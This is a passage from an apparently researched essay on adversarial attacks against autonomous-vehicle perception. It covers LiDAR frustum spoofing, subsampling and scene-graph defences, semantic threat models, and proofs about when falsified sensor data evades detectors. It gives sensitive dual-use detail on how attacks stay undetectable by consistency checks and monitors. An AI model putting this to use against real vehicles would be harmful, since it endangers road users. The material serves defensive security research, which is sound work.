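Subsampling is a defence that runs a classifier on many small random samples of the input and takes a majority vote. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) applied it to point clouds and proved that the result of the vote cannot change if an attacker alters, adds or removes no more than a certain number of points. The proof works because most small samples miss the altered points. For example, if an attacker changes 30 points in a cloud of 1,000, a random sample of 16 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61).

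Liu and colleagues tested the PointGuard defence on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 3D shapes. With samples of 16 points, they could guarantee the correct label for 69.7% of the test objects even if an attacker changed any 30 points in each. Without the defence, the same classifier got none right under attack.

If an attacker moves a whole car, all its points change, so every sample is affected. But each sample still comes from a car-shaped cluster, so the majority will probably still vote "car". That label is correct for the shape, but the vote does not test whether the car is really there. An ensemble has the same problem if all its networks recognise the shape regardless of position. Hallyburton and Pajic conclude that "no amount of sub-sampling or ensembling" can stop attacks that move an object, because the moved points keep the features of the original. They expect similar results when an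 attacker adds false points in the pattern of a real object.

This reasoning is persuasive for a complete copy of a car, but less so for the loose clusters of about 20 points that fooled detectors in the 2022 study. Those clusters have no car shape for subsampling to preserve, so it might thin them out until the detector ignores them. Hallyburton and Pajic argue from the networks' design and report no experiment with subsampling against either kind of attack.

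### A displacement of more than 40 metres

Hallyburton and Pajic also calculated how far an attacker could move an object without breaking the match between camera and LiDAR detections. They considered fusion systems that detect objects separately in each sensor's data, compare the boxes by their overlap in the image (IoU) and choose the set of pairs that agrees best overall. Such a system can also discard pairs with too little overlap, but an attack that preserves the original pairs does not trigger this check.

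The calculation maximises the total distance between the objects' original 3D positions and their altered ones. The main constraint is that each altered box, once projected into the image, must still overlap the camera's box by at least a chosen IoU. The box's volume must also stay within limits taken from real vehicles, because otherwise the attacker could move the box almost any distance by enlarging it in proportion. Hallyburton and Pajic give 150 cubic metres as the volume of a semi-truck. They add that the box should have plausible dimensions, stay on the ground, and turn only left or right, without tilting.

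Hallyburton and Pajic found that an attacker could move an object more than 40 metres while keeping the IoU above 0.9. They call such an attack undetectable, which is true for checks that only compare overlap in a single frame. Their calculation alters the bounding boxes directly, so it does not test whether a detector would produce those boxes from altered LiDAR points.

### The proposed scene-graph architecture

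As a remedy, Hallyburton and Pajic want software to check information that a list of boxes lacks, such as which vehicle is in front of another. A camera image may show a van partly hiding a truck, which means the van is in front. If an attacker moves the van behind the truck in the LiDAR data, its projected box can still match the camera's box, but the order of the two vehicles contradicts the image.

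The proposed system first builds a scene graph from each sensor's data. The graph's nodes are objects, and its edges are relations such as "in front of", "left of", "occluding", "following" and "close to". For LiDAR, an ordinary detector produces 3D boxes, and handwritten geometric rules derive the relations from them. For the camera, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, lists the objects and relations in the image. The system therefore still relies on neural networks for both sensors.

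Vision-language models are expensive to run and respond slowly, so Hallyburton and Pajic plan to train smaller models to produce scene graphs. They favour transformers because these can relate distant parts of an image, while convolutional networks mostly capture local features. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that vision-language models are good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control, and that they lack spatial awareness on their own. Waymo uses them for high-level hints and leaves immediate control to faster components that combine data from the sensors. Errors in the spatial relations of a camera graph could cause false alarms or missed attacks.

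The second part checks each graph separately against knowledge of the physical world. One method compares the graph with a large store of common-sense facts in numerical form, and another rejects graphs that break explicit rules. *LogicDef*, an existing defence for image classifiers described in the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), similarly derives logic rules from a scene graph and checks them against a database of common-sense knowledge. But a frustum attack can pass such a check, because a van behind a truck is an ordinary scene.

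The third part compares the graphs from different sensors. The software matches the objects in one graph to those in the other, then matches the relations between them. If a relation has no counterpart, the software must determine whether noise or an attack explains the difference. A graph neural network, which processes nodes and edges directly, could learn to make this comparison instead. Either way, the output marks each object and relation as consistent or inconsistent. Hallyburton and Pajic think this output could also help infer what the attacker changed.

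This comparison requires at least one sensor that the attacker has not made consistent with the others. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) found a similar limit in a system that used logical rules to link the outputs of several image classifiers. The rules greatly increased certified robustness when attackers had compromised few of the classifiers, but the advantage shrank when they had compromised about half.

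Finally, the fusion software uses the results of both checks to give less weight to inconsistent detections when it updates its estimate of the scene. It can also use relations to match camera detections to LiDAR detections. Hallyburton and Pajic tried graph building and the cross-sensor comparison on a few scenes, but left the common-sense check and the new fusion software for later work. Hallyburton's dissertation, *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (2025), proposes the architecture for single vehicles with several complementary sensors. For groups of vehicles that share data, it develops a separate method that estimates how much to trust each vehicle.

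### Others who want explicit structure

Many researchers think perception needs explicit structure, though few reached this view through LiDAR attacks. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) argued that objects can combine in so many ways that no training set could cover them all, and that deep networks "in their current forms" were very unlikely to cope. They preferred compositional models, which represent objects and their parts explicitly and can apply that knowledge to new combinations.

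In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) proved that in some cases a system trained as a single unit needs exponentially more training examples than one divided into meaningful components. Their result concerns the very high accuracy that driving requires and does not involve an attacker.

Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a cyclist who disappears behind a turning car and then reappears. A detector that processes each frame separately has no basis for reporting the cyclist while the car blocks the view. Their system adds rules about space, motion and the persistence of objects, so it can infer that the cyclist is still there. The rules also help it track each object's identity and explain its conclusions. Suchan and colleagues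 consider these explanations important for legal and ethical accountability.

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured what networks fail to learn from data alone. They wrote 243 rules for labels in driving videos, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six leading models each broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Correcting the outputs guaranteed that they obeyed every rule, and combining this with training on the rules raised the best model's average precision from 30.78 to 31.81. The study supports the claim that accurate networks can fail to learn simple logic. However, its rules would not stop a frustum attack, because they govern the labels within each box and a relocated car can keep all its labels. Obeying rules also does not prove that a network has learned the right concepts, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic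 AI* (2025) warns.

DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on neuro-symbolic systems because it regards learned systems as opaque and fragile, and purely symbolic systems as possible to assure but unable to handle the uncertainty of the real world.

Waymo has adopted some explicit structure in its robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its main model outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road alongside learned features, so that other software can check correctness and safety while the car drives. A separate validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argued that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk because even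 the best models hallucinate. But Waymo also favours fewer, larger models that learn what matters from data instead of "brittle human priors", and its validation layer also uses AI. Neither of Waymo's posts addresses LiDAR spoofing.

Vision researchers still disagree about how much structure to design by hand. *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara et al., 2026) collects several positions. Yuki Asano expects a capable system to need separate modules for perception, memory and a model of the world, but thinks they could all be neural. Robert Geirhos favors large models that generate video. He argues that a classifier can learn to report a cow whenever it detects grass, but a model that generates the whole scene must also get the cow, the lighting and the shadows right. If he is right, networks may match patterns because their training tasks are easy, and a network trained on a harder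 task could learn some of the relations that Hallyburton and Pajic want to make explicit.

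## The view that robustness analysis needs a wider definition of attack

Other researchers would keep the networks and change the tests. They blame a threat model that lets an attacker adjust pixel values slightly but not repaint, rotate or move anything. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) proposes searching over changes that mean something in the application, such as changes to a car's position or the brightness of the scene. A specification of the whole system would then separate harmful errors from harmless ones, and engineers would retrain the network on the errors they found. The paper gives priority to these meaningful changes but does not suggest ignoring arbitrary pixel changes.

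### An emergency brake and a cow

Their case study is an automatic emergency brake. A network classifies images from the car's camera, and a controller brakes if the network reports an obstacle. The specification says nothing about images. It requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle at every moment of the test:

‖x_car(t) − x_obstacle(t)‖ ≥ 2 for all t from 0 to T

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so nobody can test every possible image. Dreossi and colleagues therefore began by analysing the braking system without the network, first assuming that the classifier was always right and then that it was always wrong. The outcome depends on the network only in situations that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second. They could leave all other situations out of the search, because in those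 the car either stays safe even when the classifier is wrong or violates the specification even when it is right.

A second program then generated images of the remaining situations. It moved the other car nearer or farther, shifted it sideways and changed the brightness, so it searched over three numbers instead of 1.8 million. Whenever the network misclassified an image, the first program checked whether the error would break the 2-metre rule. In tests of Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, one misclassified image showed the other car too far away to matter. Another showed it slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to cause a violation.

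The retraining experiment used a driving simulator with a cow as the obstacle. The team generated 1,000 road images with and without cows and trained a small network that reached 95% accuracy. They then varied the cow's orientation, sideways position and colour until they found configurations in which the car hit it. After they added misclassified images to the training data, the retrained networks scored about 92% on validation images. The car still hit the cow in an adversarial configuration, but at a lower speed, because the network detected the cow earlier and the car braked sooner. Retraining therefore made the collision less severe but did not prevent it, though one simulated car and one kind of obstacle are limited evidence.

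The team also tried a loss function that ignores errors where the wrong class leads by only a small margin, so that training focuses on confident mistakes. With a margin of 0.1, accuracy was 89% on the earlier failures and 50% on the original test images. Dreossi and colleagues called the result preliminary, but it may be weaker than that. The network's log-loss, which measures how well its confidence matches the right answers, was about 0.7 on both sets, close to the 0.69 that a network would score by always giving each of two classes a probability of 50%.

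### One angle instead of 784 pixels

A search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, adapted the mathematics of Lp certificates to meaningful changes. In the usual threat model the attacker submits x + δ, and the limit applies to δ, which has one number for every pixel. They replaced this with

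x′ = g(x, a₁, …, aₖ), where ‖(a₁, …, aₖ)‖ₚ ≤ r

Here g is the function that carries out the change, the a's are its parameters and r is the limit. Rotation needs one parameter, and brightness combined with contrast needs two. If g has one parameter per pixel and adds it to that pixel's value, the formula becomes the ordinary Lp threat model, so the new definition includes the old one.

To rotate an image by an angle θ, software works out where each new pixel came from. For a pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, the source is

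i′ = i cos θ − j sin θ, j′ = j cos θ + i sin θ

The source point usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the original pixels less than one unit away, giving more weight to the nearer ones. For example, with θ = 30° the pixel at (10, 0) comes from (8.66, 5). The pixel at (9, 5) gets a weight of 0.66 and the one at (8, 5) gets 0.34. If the first is white (1) and the second black (0), the new pixel is 0.66. Rotation may change a large share of the 784 pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but the attacker chooses only θ.

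Testing many angles cannot prove that a network is safe, because an angle between two tested ones could still fool it. Mohapatra and colleagues instead wrote g as extra layers in front of the network. The combined network takes the angle as its input, so existing Lp verifiers can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of angles.

The gain is clearest for colour. A simpler method calculates how much each pixel could change under a hue shift and gives the verifier those ranges, but the ranges also include many images that no single shift could produce. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, this method certified an average shift of only 0.2° out of 360°. Using the extra layers and splitting the hue range into smaller intervals raised the average to 58°. An attack that tried a grid of hues needed an average shift of 87° to fool the network, so the true average limit lies between 58°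 and 87°.

Rotation was harder to certify, because a pixel's influence on another is zero at most angles and rises and falls within a narrow range of angles. Mohapatra and colleagues had to certify half a degree at a time and split each step into 100 parts. The table shows some of their averages over 200 test images.

| Network | Certified rotation | Rotation at which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
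| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| Handwritten digits, trained against L∞ attacks | 45.49° | 46.02° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10.65° | 30.81° |
| German traffic signs | 31.53° | 33.43° |

The network trained against L∞ attacks failed at a smaller angle than the ordinary network. The ordinary network's average certified angle is slightly larger than the angle that fooled the L∞-trained network, so a weak attack cannot explain the difference. However, the difference is small and comes from a single pair of networks.

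Training on the same kind of change used in the attack helped only a little. After the traffic-sign network was trained on hue-shifted images, the average shift needed to fool it rose from 143° to 148°. All these networks were small image classifiers, not detectors or fusion systems.

### Early failures outside the Lp limit

Larger failures had already appeared in 2018. Mądry's team had trained a digit classifier against L∞ attacks, and nobody had broken it within its stated limit. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only the background of the images. They left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke untouched, so the digits stayed legible. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the network and typically found an error within six attempts.

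Other attacks of the period changed colour and texture. Mohapatra and colleagues describe one that altered both and made a large Lp change that people still could not easily notice. The problem also affected detectors. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around the background of a picture occasionally made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

These attacks do not break an Lp defence under the field's own rules. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must stay within the threat model stated for the defence. An attack outside that model can show that the defence has limited practical use, but it does not disprove the claim made for the defence. This is a fair rule for judging a paper, but it gives a carmaker no reason to rely on the paper's result.

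Goodfellow and others who introduced the Lp problem hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that it had not, because the best methods optimised the Lp measure directly. However, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites findings that greater Lp robustness can also improve robustness to other changes.

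### Realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to begin with a real system and ask what an attacker could submit to it. The most restricted attacker must leave an input indistinguishable from the original. Less restricted attackers may only need to preserve the input's content, as when someone crops a pirated boxing match to evade a copyright filter. Others only need to avoid making a human observer suspicious, and the least restricted can submit anything.

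LiDAR spoofing faces almost no restriction on how the input must look, because no person inspects a point cloud before the detector processes it. The attacker's equipment sets the limits, including how many false points it can add and where. Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately from limits on the input's appearance. An Lp limit describes the physical limits badly because it excludes the frustum attack but allows small adjustments to every point in the scan, which a spoofer may be unable to make.

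They also thought researchers should compare an attack with easier ways to reach the same goal. Knocking over a stop sign, for example, requires no expertise and works in any light, while carefully altering the sign requires expertise and may not fool the network in a particular car.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others about how to weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness. They argued that a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images should count as making a system less secure, because an attacker can simply submit ordinary images until one fails. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He preferred to estimate how often an attacker would be present. If that share is q, then

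expected accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without an attacker + q × accuracy under attack

In one comparison, a defended network outperformed an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Attackers on public roads are presumably much rarer than that. But the formula behind this threshold weights every error equally, even though missing a pedestrian does far more harm than mislabelling a photograph.

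### Semantic testing in 2025 and 2026

Early semantic tests depended on simulators or on changes that a programmer could write as a formula. With image generators, testers can now describe a change in words. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test driving networks against written requirements. One requirement, based on Virginia's driving code, is that the car will not accelerate if a vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The network under test outputs acceleration and steering commands, so the tests check a driving decision rather than a label, much as Dreossi's team had proposed.

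Testing starts with 100 images on which the network meets the requirement. An image-editing model makes ten altered versions of each, changing one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front. A vision-language model compares the images that caused failures with their originals and describes the differences, and software groups similar descriptions. The next round tests the differing features more closely. The tool found that teal vehicles caused failures, although the testers had not listed teal among the colours to try.

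Turning the vehicle ahead green made the network break the requirement in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for turning it blue and 10.5% for turning it into a truck. Some changes caused more failures in combination. When the car was in the leftmost lane, where it should not steer left, new lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests and an altered traffic-light pole in 26.7%, but both together caused failures in 51.3%. A dust storm caused failures in only 2.4% of tests of a network that finds large rocks in pictures from Mars rovers.

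Mozumder and colleagues report an average failure rate of 16.3%, but this excludes several combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round, so it overstates how often a typical edit causes a failure. In separate checks, 93.4% of the edited images still met the requirement's conditions. However, the driving network was trained on simulator images, and some failures may come from traces left by the editing model rather than from the colour or lighting. The team also chose the features for convenience and expects a broader study to use lists written by domain experts.

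Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose counting an attack as successful when it makes the network break a rule, such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign", instead of when it produces a wrong label, the usual criterion. The network returns only the final label, so they add small linear classifiers that detect "red" and "octagonal" in its intermediate values. They then use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, to score how badly the network violates the rule. If the outputs are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign, one version scores the violation as 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.50. The attack alters the image to push this score towards 1.

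Such a search can expose errors that a label test would miss. If the rule is that a stop sign must be octagonal, the search could find an image that the network still labels "stop sign" even though it no longer detects an octagon. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of theirs, and that adding conditions to a rule can only narrow the set of outputs that count as a success. They hypothesize that the resulting images would be especially useful for retraining. The added classifiers can also be wrong, so an attack might fool the octagon detector without revealing any fault in the network's logic. The proposal widens only the attacker's goal, and the change to the image must still be small, usually as measured by an Lp norm.

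### The defence of Lp norms

Few defenders of Lp norms claim that the norms describe real attackers. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for robust image classifiers, calls robustness to small Lp changes "necessary but not sufficient". Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, agree in *Position* (2025) and add that the field still has not solved the "toy" problem of Lp robustness after a decade of work. Bunzel's 2026 comparison supports their view.

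Rando and colleagues write mainly about language models, where attackers can submit anything and researchers cannot agree on what counts as harm. They see this as a warning against abandoning precise problems. An Lp limit lets two teams test the same model under the same rules and see which defence is better. Attacks become improvised without one, and defenders cannot search for the worst case automatically. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a real system is valuable when the harm is clear, but they see little hope for broader problems if researchers cannot make progress on small, formal ones.

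Attacks are hard to compare even under the narrow definition, and a wider one would make comparison harder. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers have developed new attacks faster than reliable ways to compare them, and it offers a standard ranking of which attacks best expose a model's weaknesses.

Mangal and colleagues defend Lp norms on mathematical grounds. Certificates for rotation limit the angle with an Lp norm, so the newer methods build on the older ones. They also argue that no general formula can state when two images mean the same thing. A tester could train a second network to compare meanings, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, which would make any guarantee worthless. SEFAR relies on networks in this way, using one to edit the images, another to describe the changes and others to check the requirement's conditions. This is acceptable for finding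 faults but not for proving their absence. Corina Păsăreanu co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the two approaches are less opposed than the debate makes them seem.

Calling Lp robustness necessary is too strong for LiDAR. The claim holds if a realistic attacker can do everything an Lp attacker can. A spoofer who can add 20 points but cannot adjust the rest of the scan lacks some of the Lp attacker's abilities, so a detector could in principle resist spoofing and still fail an Lp test.

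Rando and colleagues note that replacing a cat with a dog is "not an interesting attack" on an image classifier, since the correct label changes too. But a LiDAR spoofer's goal can be to replace an empty road with a car in the sensor data while the real road stays empty. Most of the wider definitions do not cover this case either. When Dreossi's team moved a car in an image, its correct position moved with it, and SEFAR excludes changes to anything used in its requirement, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A tester can describe false points with a few parameters, such as their number and distance from the real car, and require the detector to keep reporting the real scene. Retraining might then teach the detector to reject a loose cluster. But if the false points copy a car exactly, retraining on single LiDAR scans cannot teach a network to tell the copy from a real car.

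## The view that the weakness lies in what the sensors measure

If two different scenes produce identical sensor data, no software can tell them apart, whether it uses a neural network or handwritten rules. On this view, the frustum attack works because of what the car measures, and neither a better network nor a wider definition of attack would stop it. Hallyburton and colleagues explained their attack this way in 2022. False points in line with a real car change only the distance that the LiDAR reports, and a single camera "cannot resolve range information". Hallyburton's dissertation, *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy*, calls LiDAR a critical part of the trusted computing base, the components that must be sound for the system to be secure.

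### False readings that match a possible true state

Control engineers had already studied the general problem in power grids and water networks. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an attack as undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation. At a single moment, and without noise, their model of the readings y is

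y = Cx + a

Here x is the true state, C is a matrix that describes what each sensor measures, and a is whatever the attacker adds. If a = Cz for some change of state z, then

y = Cx + Cz = C(x + z)

and the readings are exactly those of an honest system in state x + z.

Suppose a car stands 20 metres away at an angle of 5°. The camera measures 5°, and the LiDAR measures 5° and 20 metres. If an attacker changes the LiDAR's angle to 8°, the two angles no longer match, and no single position could produce both. If the attacker changes the distance to 40 metres instead, the readings are 5°, 5° and 40 metres. A real car 40 metres away at that angle would produce the same three numbers, so no test of those numbers can reveal the attack.

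Pasqualetti and colleagues also show how many readings an attacker must falsify. An undetectable attack on k readings exists only if some real change of state would alter exactly k of them. In the example, a real change of direction alters two readings, each from a different sensor, but a real change of distance alters only one. Extra sensors help by raising the number of readings an attacker must falsify.

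A monitor that uses a model of how the system moves is harder to deceive, because the false signal must fit that model at every instant. This is why the tracker in the 2022 study would reject a sudden jump but accepted a false car that moved smoothly. Pasqualetti and colleagues also considered monitors that add a secret test signal to the system and check for its effect. These can detect an attacker who replays old recordings, but against the strongest attacker they do no better than a monitor that only observes. The proofs assume a linear system and an attacker who knows its full state and has unlimited computing power. They describe the worst case, and a person aiming a laser at a moving car has far less knowledge and control.

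### How large an undetected error can become

In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) studied systems that use a Kalman filter and a failure detector. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker can destabilise the system without setting off the detector. Part of the condition is that the system must be unstable, meaning it drifts away from normal unless a controller keeps correcting it. Mo has since noted that the proof of one theorem in the paper was wrong, though the theorem is correct.

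Khazraei and Pajic's *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* examines estimators designed to withstand compromised sensors. These estimators take a window of recent readings and search for the explanation that involves the fewest false sensors. Khazraei and Pajic prove that an attacker can cause an unlimited error at a given moment without detection if and only if the honest sensors' readings do not determine the state. This holds even if the system is stable, and it also applies to other estimators that work on a window of readings. Checking that successive estimates fit the system's dynamics restricts such attacks, but unstable systems remain vulnerable.

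Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, extended this work to systems in which a neural network extracts the state from images. They defined an attack as perfectly stealthy if no possible alarm test does better than guessing, meaning that no test's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. They proved that this happens exactly when the attacked data and the normal data have the same probability distribution.

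For distributions that are merely close, the limit depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If

KL ≤ log(1 / (1 − ε²))

then no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the condition is a divergence of at most about 0.01. A test that raised false alarms 5% of the time could then detect at most 15% of attacks. The proof does not depend on how the test works, so it covers networks and logical rules alike. It also sets no limit on the size of the change to the input. Khazraei and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls a sensor has no reason to keep to small changes, which supports the critics of Lp norms.

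They also found that good control can make a stealthy attack easier. The attacker supplies data from a fictitious state, such as a car slightly off the centre of its lane. A controller that quickly corrects errors brings the fictitious car back to the centre, so the data look normal while the real car drifts away.

The attacker in this analysis knows the system's dynamics and can alter the camera images, which a frustum attacker cannot do. A frustum attack is therefore undetectable only if the camera images contain no information about distance.

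### Distance cues in a single image

Photographs do contain such information. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) lists the cues that people use to judge distance. Some require two eyes, a change of focus or movement, but a single still image can provide others, including relative size, height in the visual field and occlusion, in which a nearer object hides part of a farther one.

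Software can estimate an object's distance from its apparent size if it has a rough figure for the object's real size. For example, if cars are between 1.6 and 2.0 metres wide and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car that is 90 pixels wide in the image is between about 18 and 22 metres away. For a LiDAR figure of 40 metres to be right, the car would have to be far wider than a lorry.

The point where the tyres touch the road gives a second estimate. On a flat road, with a level camera at height h,

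distance = f × h / v

where f is the focal length and v is how many pixels the contact point lies below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, v is 75 pixels at 20 metres and 37.5 at 40 metres. Moving only the LiDAR points does not move the tyres in the image. But the estimate depends on the camera's angle. If the front of the car dips by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the contact point shifts by about 9 pixels, and a car 40 metres away could appear to be about 52 metres away. Occlusion is less sensitive to such errors, but it gives only the order of the objects and not the distance between them.

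Researchers have studied whether networks use these cues. Earlier work had shown that networks could estimate depth but not how, so *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) focused on position in the image and apparent size. *DepthCues* (2024) introduced a six-task benchmark that tests whether large image models understand elevation, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient.

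The 2023 study of compromised LiDARs provides the most direct evidence that such cues can expose a frustum attack. In that study, the defence that estimated 3D positions from a single image almost eliminated the unsafe driving sequences. So although one camera cannot measure the distance to an unknown object in empty space, it can estimate the distance to a familiar car on a road. Large frustum displacements are detectable in the control-theory sense, but fusion software that keeps only a 2D box from the image cannot detect them.

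Smaller displacements can still be consistent with the cues. The same uncertainty about a car's width leaves a range of about 9 metres in the estimated distance of a car 40 metres away. An unusual vehicle or a sloping road would make the estimate worse.

### Adding sensors that measure distance

Pajic's recommendation, in Duke University's *WARNING*, the original of the 2022 press release, was more redundancy, with stereo cameras as the example. Two cameras a known distance B apart see an object at slightly different positions in their images. If the difference is d pixels,

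distance = f × B / d

For cameras half a metre apart with focal lengths of 1,000 pixels, d is 25 pixels at 20 metres and 12.5 at 40. The software can calculate the distance without knowing how wide the car is. The result becomes less precise with distance. An error of half a pixel in d changes it by about 0.4 metres at 20 metres but by about 7 metres at 80. More cameras, placed farther apart, would reduce the error. The software must also compare the distances themselves. Hallyburton and colleagues expected the stereo defence LIFE to fail because it compares data in the 2D image.

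Hallyburton and Pajic, in *Securing Autonomous Vehicles Under Partial-Information Attacks*, describe radar as supplying sparse positions and Doppler measurements. The Doppler measurements give the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, without needing a second position reading. In the 2022 motorway scene, false LiDAR points made the car ahead appear to pull away, but a radar would still have measured it travelling at the victim's speed. Because its data are sparse, radar is less useful for checking an object's shape or exact outline.

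A second LiDAR adds an equally detailed measurement of distance, and an attacker would have to create matching false points in both. This protection depends on the two units failing independently. If an attacker has compromised a LiDAR model through its supply chain, a second unit of the same model may be compromised too.

Detecting a disagreement is also easier than finding the false sensor. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an attack on k readings can escape identification if and only if an undetectable attack on at most 2k readings exists. If one sensor measures a car's distance as 20 metres and another as 40, at least one is wrong, but it could be either. With a third independent reading, a single false one can be identified because the other two agree. The defence in the 2023 study had only two sources of distance, the LiDAR and the estimate from the image, so it could remove the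 phantom but not recover the real car.

### Data shared between vehicles

Another vehicle can provide the missing measurement because it sees the scene from a different place. Suppose a second car waits at a junction 20 metres to the side of the real car. From there, a shift of 20 metres along the victim's line of sight would change the real car's apparent direction by 45°, so even an ordinary camera could reveal it. But sharing data also lets an attacker use one compromised vehicle to send false reports to all the others.

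In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) estimate how far to trust each agent that contributes sensor data. The software treats each agreement or contradiction between an agent's data and the others' as evidence about that agent, and updates a probability distribution over its trustworthiness. A simple version of this update counts agreements and contradictions. An agent that starts with one of each, then agrees eight times and contradicts the others twice, has an expected trust of 9/12, or 0.75. The fusion software gives less weight to data from agents with low trust.

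In tests in the driving simulator CARLA, the method removed 94% of the error the attack added in one case and 76% in another. It identified compromised agents with close to 90% accuracy. These are good results, but they come from simulation, and the method weakens when attackers coordinate or when few agents have overlapping views. On an empty road, there may be no other agent nearby. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (2025), by the same researchers, proposes a trust-based method for surveillance drones.

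Before treating a missing report as a contradiction, the software needs an estimate of what each agent can see. A car that does not report a pedestrian behind a bus may have a blocked view. MATE estimates each agent's field of view by ray tracing, taking the farthest LiDAR return in each direction as the limit of the sensor's view. Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, found that this method is easy to attack. With no more than 150 false points, an attacker could make the estimated field of view include regions hidden from the sensor. A car that reports accurately could then lose trust for failing to report an object it could not see.

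Their replacement is a neural network trained on both normal and attacked data. It resisted the kinds of attack used in training, and its uncertainty rose under other kinds, so the rise could serve as an alarm. They argue that filtering out stray points would stop only simple attacks, because an attacker can adapt the false points to the filter. An attacker might also adapt to the network, which brings learned pattern recognition back into a defence meant to depend on independent measurements.

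### Authenticating data and laser pulses

Engineers can also make existing measurements harder to forge. Message authentication codes let a controller check that nobody has altered a sensor's message in transit, but using them continuously takes computing time and network capacity. Khazraei and Pajic proved that authenticating some sensors' messages only occasionally can still keep a stealthy attacker from causing an unlimited error, as long as the gaps between authenticated messages are limited.

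Message authentication protects the connection between the sensor and the computer, but not the light that enters the sensor. If a spoofer's pulse produces a false point, the LiDAR sends an authentic message containing a wrong distance. A LiDAR can counter this by varying the timing or shape of its pulses unpredictably and accepting only echoes that match. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that secret test signals do not help against the strongest attacker, who can add any value to a compromised reading. Their finding does not rule out this defense, because a laser spoofer must first get the LiDAR to accept a pulse.

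The protection from recognising pulses depends on where the attacker wants the false point to appear. To create a point nearer than the spoofing device, the attacker must predict the pulse pattern, because the false pulse has to arrive before an echo from the device's own position could. For a point farther away, the attacker has time to receive the pulse and send back a copy, which may carry the right pattern. Recognising pulses does not protect against an attacker who has compromised the LiDAR and changes the distances after the sensor has accepted a genuine echo.

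## Whether the detectors ignore evidence they already have

When a detector reports a false car, the network is at fault if its input contained evidence that the car was false. Otherwise, no network could have done better with the same data, and the fault lies with the sensors. One way to check is to run a different program on the same input. If that program rejects the false car without also rejecting many real ones, the input contained evidence that the detector failed to use.

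### Half-hidden cars on an open road

Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the 2020 study that introduced CARLO. They first asked why an earlier attack had made Baidu's Apollo report a car a few metres ahead from 60 false points, when a real car at that distance returns about 2,000.

A real car can return few points when another object hides most of it or when it is far away. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors had learned to accept sparse cars without learning what makes them sparse. In each of 100 KITTI scans, they moved the points of a partly hidden car to a spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. A real car there would be in full view, so a detector should not accept a fragment of one as a car. Apollo, PointPillars and PointRCNN reported a car every time, and in 99.5% of cases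 their confidence changed by less than 10%. The same thing happened when the points came from 100 cars that were originally more than 30 metres away.

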